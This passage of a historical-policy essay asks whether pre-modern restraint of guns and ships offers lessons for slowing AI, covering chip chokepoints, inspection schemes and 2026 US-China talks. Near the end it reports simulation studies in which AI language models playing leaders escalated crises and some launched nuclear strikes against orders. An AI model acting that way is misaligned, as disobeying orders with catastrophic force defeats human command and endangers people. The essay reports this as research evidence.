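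But a ruler can sometimes enforce a ban without controlling production. Bologna had no power over the gunmakers near Brescia, so its officers searched people at the city gates and in the streets. This worked because a man who wanted to use a wheellock in town had to carry it past them. Chinese officials had no such advantage, because smugglers could land almost anywhere along the coast. Control of production makes a ban easier to enforce, but a ruler must also want one. Venice ruled the valley where the gunmakers worked and wanted them to stay in business.

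Restraint was possible even among many rivals, as Bologna and the towns that banned ribbon looms show. The absence of rivals matters much more for weapons that armies depend on. Armies did not depend on small wheellocks, so a prince lost little by banning them.

Sixteenth-century English law restricted guns less in the places where an enemy was most likely to appear. England licensed handguns, set a property qualification for owning them and banned the smallest, but Fletcher notes significant exemptions for people who lived near the coast or the Scottish border. Country dwellers had exemptions too, so defence was not the only consideration.

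Every ruler in the table had some stake in restraint, so having one cannot explain why some bans worked and others failed. Siu argues that even the Ming court, which historians often describe as hostile to trade, restricted private voyages partly to increase its own revenue from sea trade.

The cases differ much more in whether the people who had to carry out the orders had an interest in doing so. The officials who ended the Ming voyages had resented paying for them. Tokugawa lords gained authority over villagers by licensing their guns, and ribbon-makers had good reason to report a neighbour's forbidden loom. By contrast, kings needed their crossbowmen, and officials on the Chinese coast took a share of the smuggling. Bologna falls in between, because its police made arrests while its leading families demanded armed escorts. This condition fits all six cases better than isolation, unity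 or a lack of rivals does. However, it is easy to find such an interest once one knows how a ban turned out.

### Whether strong government came first

Even willing officials need a government that can pay and direct them. Many Italian states struggled to do this, and Reason quotes Fletcher's judgement that arms control was "only ever as strong as the state".

Guns may themselves have made states strong. The historian Geoffrey Parker argued that gunpowder weapons forced European rulers to raise larger armies, and that supplying those armies made their governments more efficient. *Guns and Government* (Morillo 1995) tested this argument by comparing Europe with Japan. In Europe, guns and governments developed together over centuries, so it is hard to tell which came first, but the matchlock reached Japan at a known date, 1543. The main changes in Japanese government should have come well after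 that date if guns caused them, and should already have been under way if strong government came first.

Morillo found that after the Onin War ended in 1477, Japan's regional lords built compact domains, wrote law codes and increasingly paid their warriors in rice instead of land. By 1491 one of them, Hōjō Sōun, was keeping conquered land under his own administration and using the income to pay for his army.

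Armies were changing too. The price of one famous sword would buy spears for a hundred men, according to a collection of advice from about 1481 attributed to the lord Asakura Toshikage. Forces in the Onin War had numbered between 1,000 and 5,000, but by the 1550s single domains could raise 10,000 or more, increasingly infantry. Muskets mattered little in battle until the early 1560s, when lords gave them to foot soldiers already used to following orders.

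The evidence is better for government than for army size. Morillo admits that figures for army sizes just after 1477 are scarce, and his dated figures for single domains begin in 1559, sixteen years after the matchlock arrived. Galindo García also reports that Japanese armies were using simpler handguns in the 1520s, which weakens Morillo's experiment. But the lords had begun building their domains decades before that, so his main conclusion that strong government in Japan came before guns still holds.

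Governments that could drill thousands of musketeers could also register guns and inspect workshops. Japan's rulers used this ability to arm before 1600 and to restrict arms afterwards. Morillo attributes the change to the end of military competition. European governments were growing stronger too, but nobody united the continent, so they kept using their strength to compete. A strong state can therefore enforce restraint, but we cannot predict from its strength whether it will choose to.

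### Why Japan cannot separate the conditions

The shogunate restricted the Kunitomo gunsmiths in 1607, defeated the last of Ieyasu's enemies at Osaka in 1615 and expelled the Portuguese in 1639. From then until 1853, Japan had supervised gunsmiths, internal peace and nearly closed ports. For about two decades after 1615, it had peace and partly open ports, but the gunsmith controls were already in force, so historians cannot use those years to isolate the effect of peace. They also cannot isolate the effect of closed ports, because Japan never had closed ports without restrictions on gunmaking.

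Morillo thinks Japan's unity was the main cause and that closing the country "simply exaggerated" its effect. The order of events gives him some support, since large-scale war at home had mostly stopped more than twenty years before the Portuguese left. But the gunsmith controls came earlier still, and Morillo gives no production figures to separate their effect from that of peace.

The conditions also reinforced one another. Closed ports kept foreign guns from the lords, which made rebellion harder and helped preserve the peace. Peace left gunsmiths with fewer customers, so they were easier to supervise. Supervising them helped the shogunate notice when a lord seemed to be rearming. Morillo calls Tokugawa Japan a "carefully managed federation of states", because the domains survived and remained potentially independent. The shoguns had therefore partly created the absence of rivals themselves,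 and their gun controls may have helped.

Of these conditions, only the fear of war changed noticeably after 1639. When it returned in the late eighteenth century, warriors placed more orders with Sakai's gunsmiths, although the ports were still closed and the smiths still reported to a magistrate. This suggests that rivals mattered more than closed ports or official control of the smiths. But the shogunate was encouraging military training at the time, so the increase in orders doesn't show what would have happened if the lords had wanted guns and the shogun had not.

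### Beginning restraint and keeping it up

The Tokugawa needed authority over lords, villages and workshops to begin restraining guns, but that authority could not stop Perry's ships in 1853. A ruler who is able to start restraint may therefore be unable to maintain it when a strong outsider arrives.

The arrival of outsiders threatens restraint only if the technology a ruler gave up would help against them. The Portuguese reached China in the early sixteenth century with ocean-going ships and better guns. The Ming copied the guns almost at once but did not rebuild Zheng He's fleet. They could fight the Portuguese near their own coast, where good guns were far more useful than ships that could sail to Africa.

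The pressure also builds at different speeds. According to Yang's *The Nation's First Personal Firearm*, the lord of Tsushima, an island between Korea and Japan, gave King Seonjo of Korea a matchlock in 1591, but the king did not recognize its power. Japanese armies carrying matchlocks invaded the next year. The shogunate fell fifteen years after Perry arrived, whereas cheap ribbon from Basel took most of a century to wear down Saxony's loom ban.

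Restraint can also weaken a ruler's ability to respond, as the shogunate found when its gunsmiths could not supply modern weapons in quantity.

### The limits of a few famous cases

Six usable cases are too few to support a general law. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and five can combine in 32. Most of those combinations have no case, so there is no evidence of what happens under them.

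With only six cases, a condition can also match the outcomes by chance. Suppose we count four of the six restraints as successes, and some irrelevant condition was also present in four of the six. It would match the outcomes perfectly one time in fifteen. A historian who tried five unrelated conditions like this would have about a 29 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match. The interests of the enforcers may be a chance match too, so that explanation needs testing on cases that did not suggest it.

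The cases are not independent. Two of them concern the same Chinese government, and Italian rulers passed their wheellock bans knowing that their neighbours had similar ones.

Writers also chose these cases because they were already famous. Schwartz observes that scholars who keep asking why the Ottomans did not print still expect printing to revolutionize society. Guns and ocean-going ships attract similar attention because Europeans later used them to build empires. A ruler who held back an invention that never became important would probably not be on the list. Isolated rulers who banned nothing are also missing, and without them we cannot say how often isolation leads to restraint.

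People also disagree about the outcomes. Chinese Martial Studies' *Forgetting about the Gun* (2012) rightly criticizes Perrin for seeking a general law of disarmament in a single case, and notes that the lords kept their guns. But it also claims that Japan's peasants lost theirs, which the village registers contradict. Given those registers, one could reasonably count Japan as a failure, which would leave no case in which restraint succeeded under isolation.

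### Korea and Qing China

Korea under the Joseon dynasty (1392–1910, also spelled Chosŏn) was a centralized kingdom with dangerous neighbours. These rivals did not prevent it from imposing sea controls, but they did affect which ones it could enforce. The Ming restricted private voyages from 1371 and the Koreans from 1413, and Siu finds that the two courts had similar concerns about security and revenue. But the Ming focused on stopping their own people from leaving, while Korea focused on regulating foreigners who arrived. Siu attributes this difference partly to naval strength. Korean ships were at a disadvantage against Japanese fleets, so the court had to tolerate Japanese visitors and tried to limit what they did.

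Korea's experience with guns is less informative so far. King Seonjo showed no interest in the gun he was given, but he had only a year to act before the invasion. A craftsman with a single gun to copy could not have equipped an army in that time, so the invasion is not good evidence of what follows from refusing a weapon.

In 1624, after a rebellion had left the army with almost no equipment, a commander told King Injo that many rural people had stolen matchlocks. Asia Economy's *Injo Rebellion Merit Subjects Yi Gwal Father and Son* reports that he suggested buying them back with rice. He wanted to rearm the state, so a list of guns recovered this way would not be evidence of restraint.

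Figures for Korean gunmaking after 1637 would help show whether peace or state control did more to limit production. Korea submitted to the Manchus that year and then went more than two centuries without a major foreign invasion. If gun production fell sharply while the state's control of the workshops stayed the same, peace would be the likelier cause. But Korea also kept most foreigners out during those years, so the figures could not easily separate the effects of peace from those of isolation.

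Qing China had a long land frontier and traded with Europeans by sea, but faced few serious threats between about 1760 and 1839. Andrade finds that its military technology stagnated in those years. Weapons and Warfare quotes an anonymous British report of 1836 that describes coarse gunpowder, badly made matchlocks and cannon lashed to solid blocks of wood, which made them very hard to aim. The writer was not neutral, since he treated skill in war as the best measure of civilization and placed China at the bottom. But his details fit Andrade's account, and they suggest that an army's guns can stop improving even without closed ports or a ban.

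The Qing also tried to suppress guns among the Solon, hunters in the north-east who served the dynasty as soldiers and were famous for their archery. In 1750 the Qianlong emperor learned that they had started hunting with muskets. His edict, translated in *Gun Control, Qing Style* (Porter 2013), ordered a general to collect every musket and pay one tael of silver for each. It also banned the Solon from buying or making more, and offered promotion to those who excelled at archery, especially from horseback.

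In his order, the emperor expressed worry about both military skill and the loss of ancestral custom, reasons close to those Perrin attributed to the samurai. But the Qing kept guns for other troops, so the state as a whole never renounced them. Porter suspects that the Solon had switched to muskets because the guns helped them feed themselves, which would have given them a strong reason to disobey.

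By the end of the dynasty, the government's position on private guns had become harder to maintain. Officials wanted a monopoly on guns but depended on armed civilians to defend their districts, much as Bologna had come to depend on armed peasants. *Weapons of the People*, a history of private gun ownership in modern China, includes a chapter on the officials' dilemma.

Porter does not say how many muskets the Solon handed in. The emperor told his general to count the muskets exactly and store them securely, so a record of the number may survive in the archives. A second count from some years later would help show whether the hunters had bought new ones.

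## Whether the lessons carry to technologies with rivals worldwide

The Qianlong emperor could order a single general to collect every musket the Solon owned. Nobody has that kind of authority over artificial intelligence (AI), which rival states and competing companies are developing at the same time. In the debate about slowing AI, some writers still cite Japan's limits on guns as evidence that restraint can work, while others cite China's limits on ships as a warning about its harms.

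### Japan as a reason for hope

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas lists many technologies that people delayed or dropped, although many at the time thought they were inevitable. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and nobody built it. Maas is answering the many people who fear advanced AI but doubt that anyone could hold it back. They argue that a state or company that stopped would give up large military and economic advantages, perhaps to a less careful developer, and that a joint halt would be hard to negotiate and enforce. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect if states simply pursued their own interests.

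His example of restraint by government order is the Tokugawa "firearms ban", which is a much smaller precedent after historians' corrections. The shogunate licensed villagers' guns, supervised the main gunsmiths and kept out foreign weapons, but villagers and lords kept their guns throughout. This still shows that a government can restrict the trade in a weapon for generations. However, the shogunate did so after a civil war had left it with no active enemies. The pessimists' central argument is that AI developers do have rivals, so even the corrected example cannot rebut their argument.

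Two other old cases on Maas's list are also weak evidence of restraint. Nobody held back the flying shuttle, because nobody had thought of it yet, and Parliament never banned sawmills. Maas's argument depends on his twentieth-century cases, which are a better match for AI because many of the states involved had dangerous rivals.

Maas is cautious about applying even those cases to AI. In the past, it helped states hold back on their own when a project took a long time, had uncertain benefits and produced nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution owned it, or when the public disliked it. Maas judged in 2022 that AI had these features weakly or not at all. The Ming voyages, the only complete success among the older cases, fit his point about ownership, since officials could end them by controlling one treasury. AI has many funders, and companies can sell each version while they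 work on the next.

Maas adds that AI lacks many of the features that made joint weapons bans possible. He treats restraint as a backup in case nobody can make advanced AI safe. He also suggests legal measures well short of a ban, such as redirecting investment in AI hardware.

### Whether pre-modern cases count at all

Some people would dismiss Tokugawa Japan and Ming China because those societies were too different from ours. Maas argues against this in *No True Scotland* (2026), on criticalmaas. He considers five ways of deciding which past societies count as properly technological:

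- They left the monuments and roads that people associate with civilization.
- They produced great art that has survived.
- They met their people's needs better than their contemporaries did.
- They outlasted their rivals.
- They contributed to the industrial revolution.

Maas takes the last of these most seriously but finds that it excludes very little. Historians disagree about whether the industrial revolution depended on coal, a large population, printing, a culture of improvement or something else, so nobody can say whose earlier choices mattered. He proposes admitting pre-modern cases and then deciding how much weight each deserves. He accepts that recent societies can teach us more because they are more like ours.

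This rule is sensible. The best argument against it comes from the economist Robert Heilbroner, whom Maas quotes. Heilbroner thought that capitalism made the direction of technical change more predictable, whereas in ancient China or Rome it was more a matter of chance. If he was right, we can learn little from a shogun's success about restraint under capitalism. But commercial pressure to adopt new technology is older than modern industry. In the seventeenth century, merchants in Basel were already taking business from towns that had banned the ribbon loom.

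Maas also suggests that a single invention may be easier to study in pre-modern societies, because change was slow and the next invention did not soon arrive to obscure its effects. That may be true of a technology's effects on society, but it is less true of the causes of restraint, since peace, closed ports and controls on gunsmiths overlapped in Japan for two centuries.

### Ming China as a warning

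In March 2023, leading figures in the technology industry called for a pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A poll the next month found that almost 70 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause. Human Progress, a website run by the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, offered the Ming dynasty as a "cautionary tale". In its account, Ming rulers valued stability over progress, restricted private sea trade and burned Zheng He's fleet, which helped Europe to overtake China. The website warned that a pause in AI could set the United States back for decades.

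Much of this account is wrong. Officials ended the voyages mainly to regain control of public money, and the story that the fleet was burned was added later. Private yards could still build large ships in 1550, and the Ming kept improving their guns until the dynasty fell. China's military technology fell far behind Europe's only in the eighteenth century, under the Qing.

The comparison would be poor even if the history were right. The essay blames China's defeats in the Opium Wars of the nineteenth century on decisions made in the fourteenth and fifteenth, a far longer period than a six-month pause. Its one good point is that Europeans gained from naval technology that China had neglected. A country that stops alone may help those that continue. This is a fair objection to a halt by the United States alone, but it has little bearing on one that its rivals join.

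### What an analogy can establish

Arguments about AI draw on nuclear weapons far more often than on the samurai. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that try to learn about governing AI from nuclear history. Critics object that the two technologies are too different for this, but Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. People can use it to describe a rivalry precisely with concepts such as deterrence, to warn against approaches that have failed, and to win a hearing for radical proposals by showing that serious people once considered equally ambitious ones.

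The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the works that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and rivals will likewise not accept AI rules that lock in one country's lead.

Pre-modern cases can also supply concepts and warnings. The idea of a chokepoint is useful for thinking about AI even though chips have little in common with matchlocks. Sakai's busy workshops show that controlling one centre of production achieves little if there is another. Using the old cases to widen the range of options people consider is much riskier. A legend may get a proposal considered as well as a true story does, but only until an opponent checks it. For example, a campaigner who cites Japan's gun ban may have to explain why villagers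 in some domains owned more guns than the warriors did.

Hatz also describes limits on any such comparison: there has been only one nuclear age, nobody can rerun it to see what else might have happened, and the surviving records may be biased. The records for the older cases are even thinner. Perrin tried only to refute the claim that people always use what they invent, and a single true case would be enough for that. But we cannot use the six usable cases to estimate the odds that restraint would work for AI.

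### Isolation and rivals

AI development has no equivalent of Japan's closed ports. The shogunate could confine Dutch traders to one island in Nagasaki harbour, whereas AI researchers publish new methods for anyone to read. A finished AI model is also easy to move. It consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. The weights of the largest publicly downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

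Isolation was not essential in the older cases, and the presence of rivals is the more serious difference. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the United States and China as both the main developers of AI and the dominant world powers. In Hoffman's tournament model, evenly matched rivals put in the most effort. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz summarizes, a technology race is also especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. The model even suggests that spending on safety can increase the risk, because developers who feel safer may release immature systems sooner.

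Bologna kept its wheellock ban despite having armed neighbours because its army could do without small wheellocks. Some uses of AI may be like that, but others are much closer to the matchlock. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme to link commanders with information from every branch of the armed forces. AI would sort the information so that commanders could decide faster, and the plan extends to the systems that control nuclear weapons. Dafoe's argument about competition implies that neither the United States nor a rival could easily give up such an advantage while the other kept it.

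The wheellock bans suggest starting with narrower rules. According to Hatz, many proposals for controlling military AI already do this, because broad bans on software would be very hard to verify. Scharre and Lamberth, for example, look for specific capabilities that both sides want to limit and can check. Gunsmiths' responses in Bologna show the weakness of narrow rules, since people can work out from a precise definition exactly what to build instead.

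### A chokepoint that could erode

Control of production is the condition that AI comes closest to meeting. Training one of the most advanced models may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a small number of factories make nearly all of the best ones. These factories depend on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres. The early Tokugawa shoguns had no comparable hold on gun production, because they controlled Kunitomo but left Sakai free to supply the lords.

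Barnett describes how governments could use this concentration. They would ban training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. They would move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they left the factories and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Rival states would inspect one another. People could go on using existing models, so they would give up much less than if AI were switched off.

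Barnett is mainly concerned that governments could lose this option before they decide whether to use it. The table pairs some of the ways this might happen with the nearest pre-modern case. The last column gives Barnett's judgement of whether governments could reverse the change.

| What could go wrong | Nearest older case | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers and ordinary buyers spread chips too widely to track | Hidden guns in Japanese villages | With difficulty |
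| New chip factories open in many places | Sakai's workshops | With difficulty |
| Better methods let people train strong models on fewer chips | Bologna's small guns with new locks | Almost impossible |
| Somebody releases or steals a dangerous model | The merchant who taught Ch'oe Musŏn to make gunpowder | Almost impossible |
| Rival governments refuse inspections | None, since the shogun could simply question his gunsmiths | Yes |

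Better training methods may be the hardest of these to stop. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today, about 410 could train it in the same time after five years at the slower rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the faster rate. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, as Bologna kept widening its definition of a forbidden gun, and each change would bring more people under inspection. Barnett therefore thinks governments would need to restrict some AI research to slow progress for more than a few months.

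A dangerous model would be even harder to control once somebody had trained it. It could run on a few chips, and its developer would find it nearly impossible to prove that every copy was gone. A smith needed time and iron to make each gun hidden in a Japanese village, but copying a model takes almost no time or materials. The shogunate could still achieve something by licensing guns long after they had spread, whereas Barnett argues that governments would need to act before anyone trained a dangerous model. Nobody knows how to recognize in advance when a model is about to become dangerous, so governments that wait for a clear sign could act too late.

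Using the chokepoint to restrict supply can also help to destroy it. Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking machines, to stop production from spreading. But Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The commentators have an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because a buyer who expects to lose a supplier has good reason to build a replacement. China could then have its own supply chain by the time the American and Chinese governments wanted to limit production together, and each would have to trust the other to limit its own factories.

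### What governments and companies stand to gain

Rulers in the older cases usually restricted whatever threatened them and kept whatever made them stronger. AI could threaten a government by enriching companies until they rivalled it, but it could also strengthen the government by giving it better soldiers and police. The theory that rulers protect their own power therefore doesn't clearly predict whether a government will restrict AI, at least until we know which effect that government expects to be larger.

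The public positions of the two main governments are just as mixed. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Donald Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi Jinping, who says AI must develop under human control. Yet *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American officials were discussing limits while Trump rejected them in public. Meanwhile, Beijing was promoting open-source AI to the rest of the world. Anyone can download and copy an open model, so this policy could make human control harder if those models became dangerous.

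Armed forces also have reason to be cautious because they need weapons that obey orders. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which five AI language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear attacks. A study the following year found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against orders. All these models are now out of date, and simulations are very different from real command. But a general who had seen such results might want limits on these systems whatever the enemy did. Ming officers on the steppe had a similar reason for preferring their old handguns to the matchlock, which was a better gun but might fail in the wind.

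A ban also depends on the people who have to carry it out. AI companies would have to report their training and open their data centres. They have much to lose, and Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint, as they already do against other regulation. Many of their leaders believe in building advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from it. The Brescian gunmakers were in a similar position, and used their importance to Venice to win privileges. The public may also resist a ban on AI as more people come to depend on it at work and at home.

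Some people inside the companies might report violations, as ribbon-makers reported forbidden looms. Barnett recommends regular interviews with researchers and legal protection for employees who report dangerous work. Relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. Such a programme would be easier to hide if AI systems took over the research.

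### Inspection in place of a hegemon

Advocates of restraint can reply that rivals do not need a hegemon if they can check on one another. In Hoffman's model, such checks would have to offset the gain from cheating. In the earlier example, two equal rulers could each expect to gain 35 if both limited their effort and 15 if neither did, but one who cheated could expect about 50.

Inspection can fail quite often and still deter cheating. If inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other ruler to return to full effort, both rulers end up with 15. Cheating then stops being worthwhile once inspectors catch more than about 43 per cent of cheats in time. The threshold is higher if a secret lead is decisive, as some people fear it could be in AI. A cheat who escaped notice would then win the whole prize and gain 73, so inspectors would need to catch about two cheats in three.

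Nuclear rivals have found ways to verify limits on each other's weapons. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite their deep mistrust. Another treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz, experts developed equipment that could tell the two missiles apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off.

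No test can show in advance, to the satisfaction of experts on both sides, that an AI model will not do something harmful. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI also changes so fast that a treaty could be out of date before negotiators finished it. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal limits, and recommend smaller steps to build confidence, such as sharing information about military research.

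Inspectors can count chips without having to judge what a model will do. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that verification could become no harder than it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on hardware and governments prepared the methods in advance. Others in the review point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. But a very large number of chips needs a large building and a lot of electricity. Barnett thinks satellite images, power supplies and sales records could reveal many undeclared sites, and that future chips could be designed to work only after reporting their location. The shogunate had only road guards and village searches, and it was still finding hidden guns in the 1830s.

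Modern monitoring could therefore make enforcement much easier, but governments would still have to allow the monitoring. Military data centres are the hardest problem, because a state may refuse to open them to inspectors even if it has nothing to hide. Past agreements have also depended on timing. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They see no similar understanding about AI yet. Even successful agreements may not last. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

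Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rival powers could deter each other from seeking sole control of superhuman AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt, a scheme Hatz also describes. Rivals would then punish a state for racing ahead, whereas Diamond argues that they punish a state for holding back. But each side would have to know what the other was building, so the scheme needs good intelligence as much as a treaty needs inspectors. A mistaken attack could also start the conflict that the threat was meant to prevent.

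### The danger in the powers themselves

Opponents of strict controls argue that even with perfect inspection, a body that controlled the world's computing would hold great power, and its leaders might use it to make their own rule permanent. Uranium is easier to control safely because it has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the power stations and leave electricity users alone. Chips have many ordinary uses, and critics argue that no known technique can detect dangerous uses without intruding on everyone else.

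The Japanese case supports this worry. Tokugawa gun controls belonged to a system in which neighbours policed one another and the shogun held lords' families hostage. Kopel made a similar point about Perrin's story, and the point still holds after that story is corrected, because these other controls were real.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, replies that existing institutions have produced long pauses, for example in nuclear power. It argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because innovation needs educated people, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, whereas copying needs far less. The older cases partly support this. The shogunate stopped Ikkansai's new air gun almost at once but never got rid of the matchlock. The argument is less reassuring about AI systems that people already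 have, and AI companies have plenty of capital and good prospects of profit.

The power that controls would require depends mainly on how many chips a dangerous model needs. As long as it needs tens of thousands, inspectors can check only large data centres, but if one home computer were enough, they would have to search homes. People who fear an abusive regime but would accept some limits therefore have a reason to prefer early limits to late ones.

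### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in September 2026, and Trump and Xi then met in Washington. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit, but it ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes. The next day, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

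The channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The governments also planned to share their best methods for testing advanced models. These are the kind of confidence-building steps that Fujimoto and Benz recommend. Because neither country has to give anything up, the steps are easier to agree on than limits would be, but they do not amount to restraint.

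A week later the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) said that they agreed to set minimum safety rules, but that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Such limits are meant to protect a lead, like Marcian's ban on selling weapons to barbarians, and they do not show that Washington wants less AI for itself.

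In the most specific promise, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen wrote that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would be difficult to verify, because an inspector can count missiles but could not easily tell whether an officer had weighed an AI system's advice or simply approved it.
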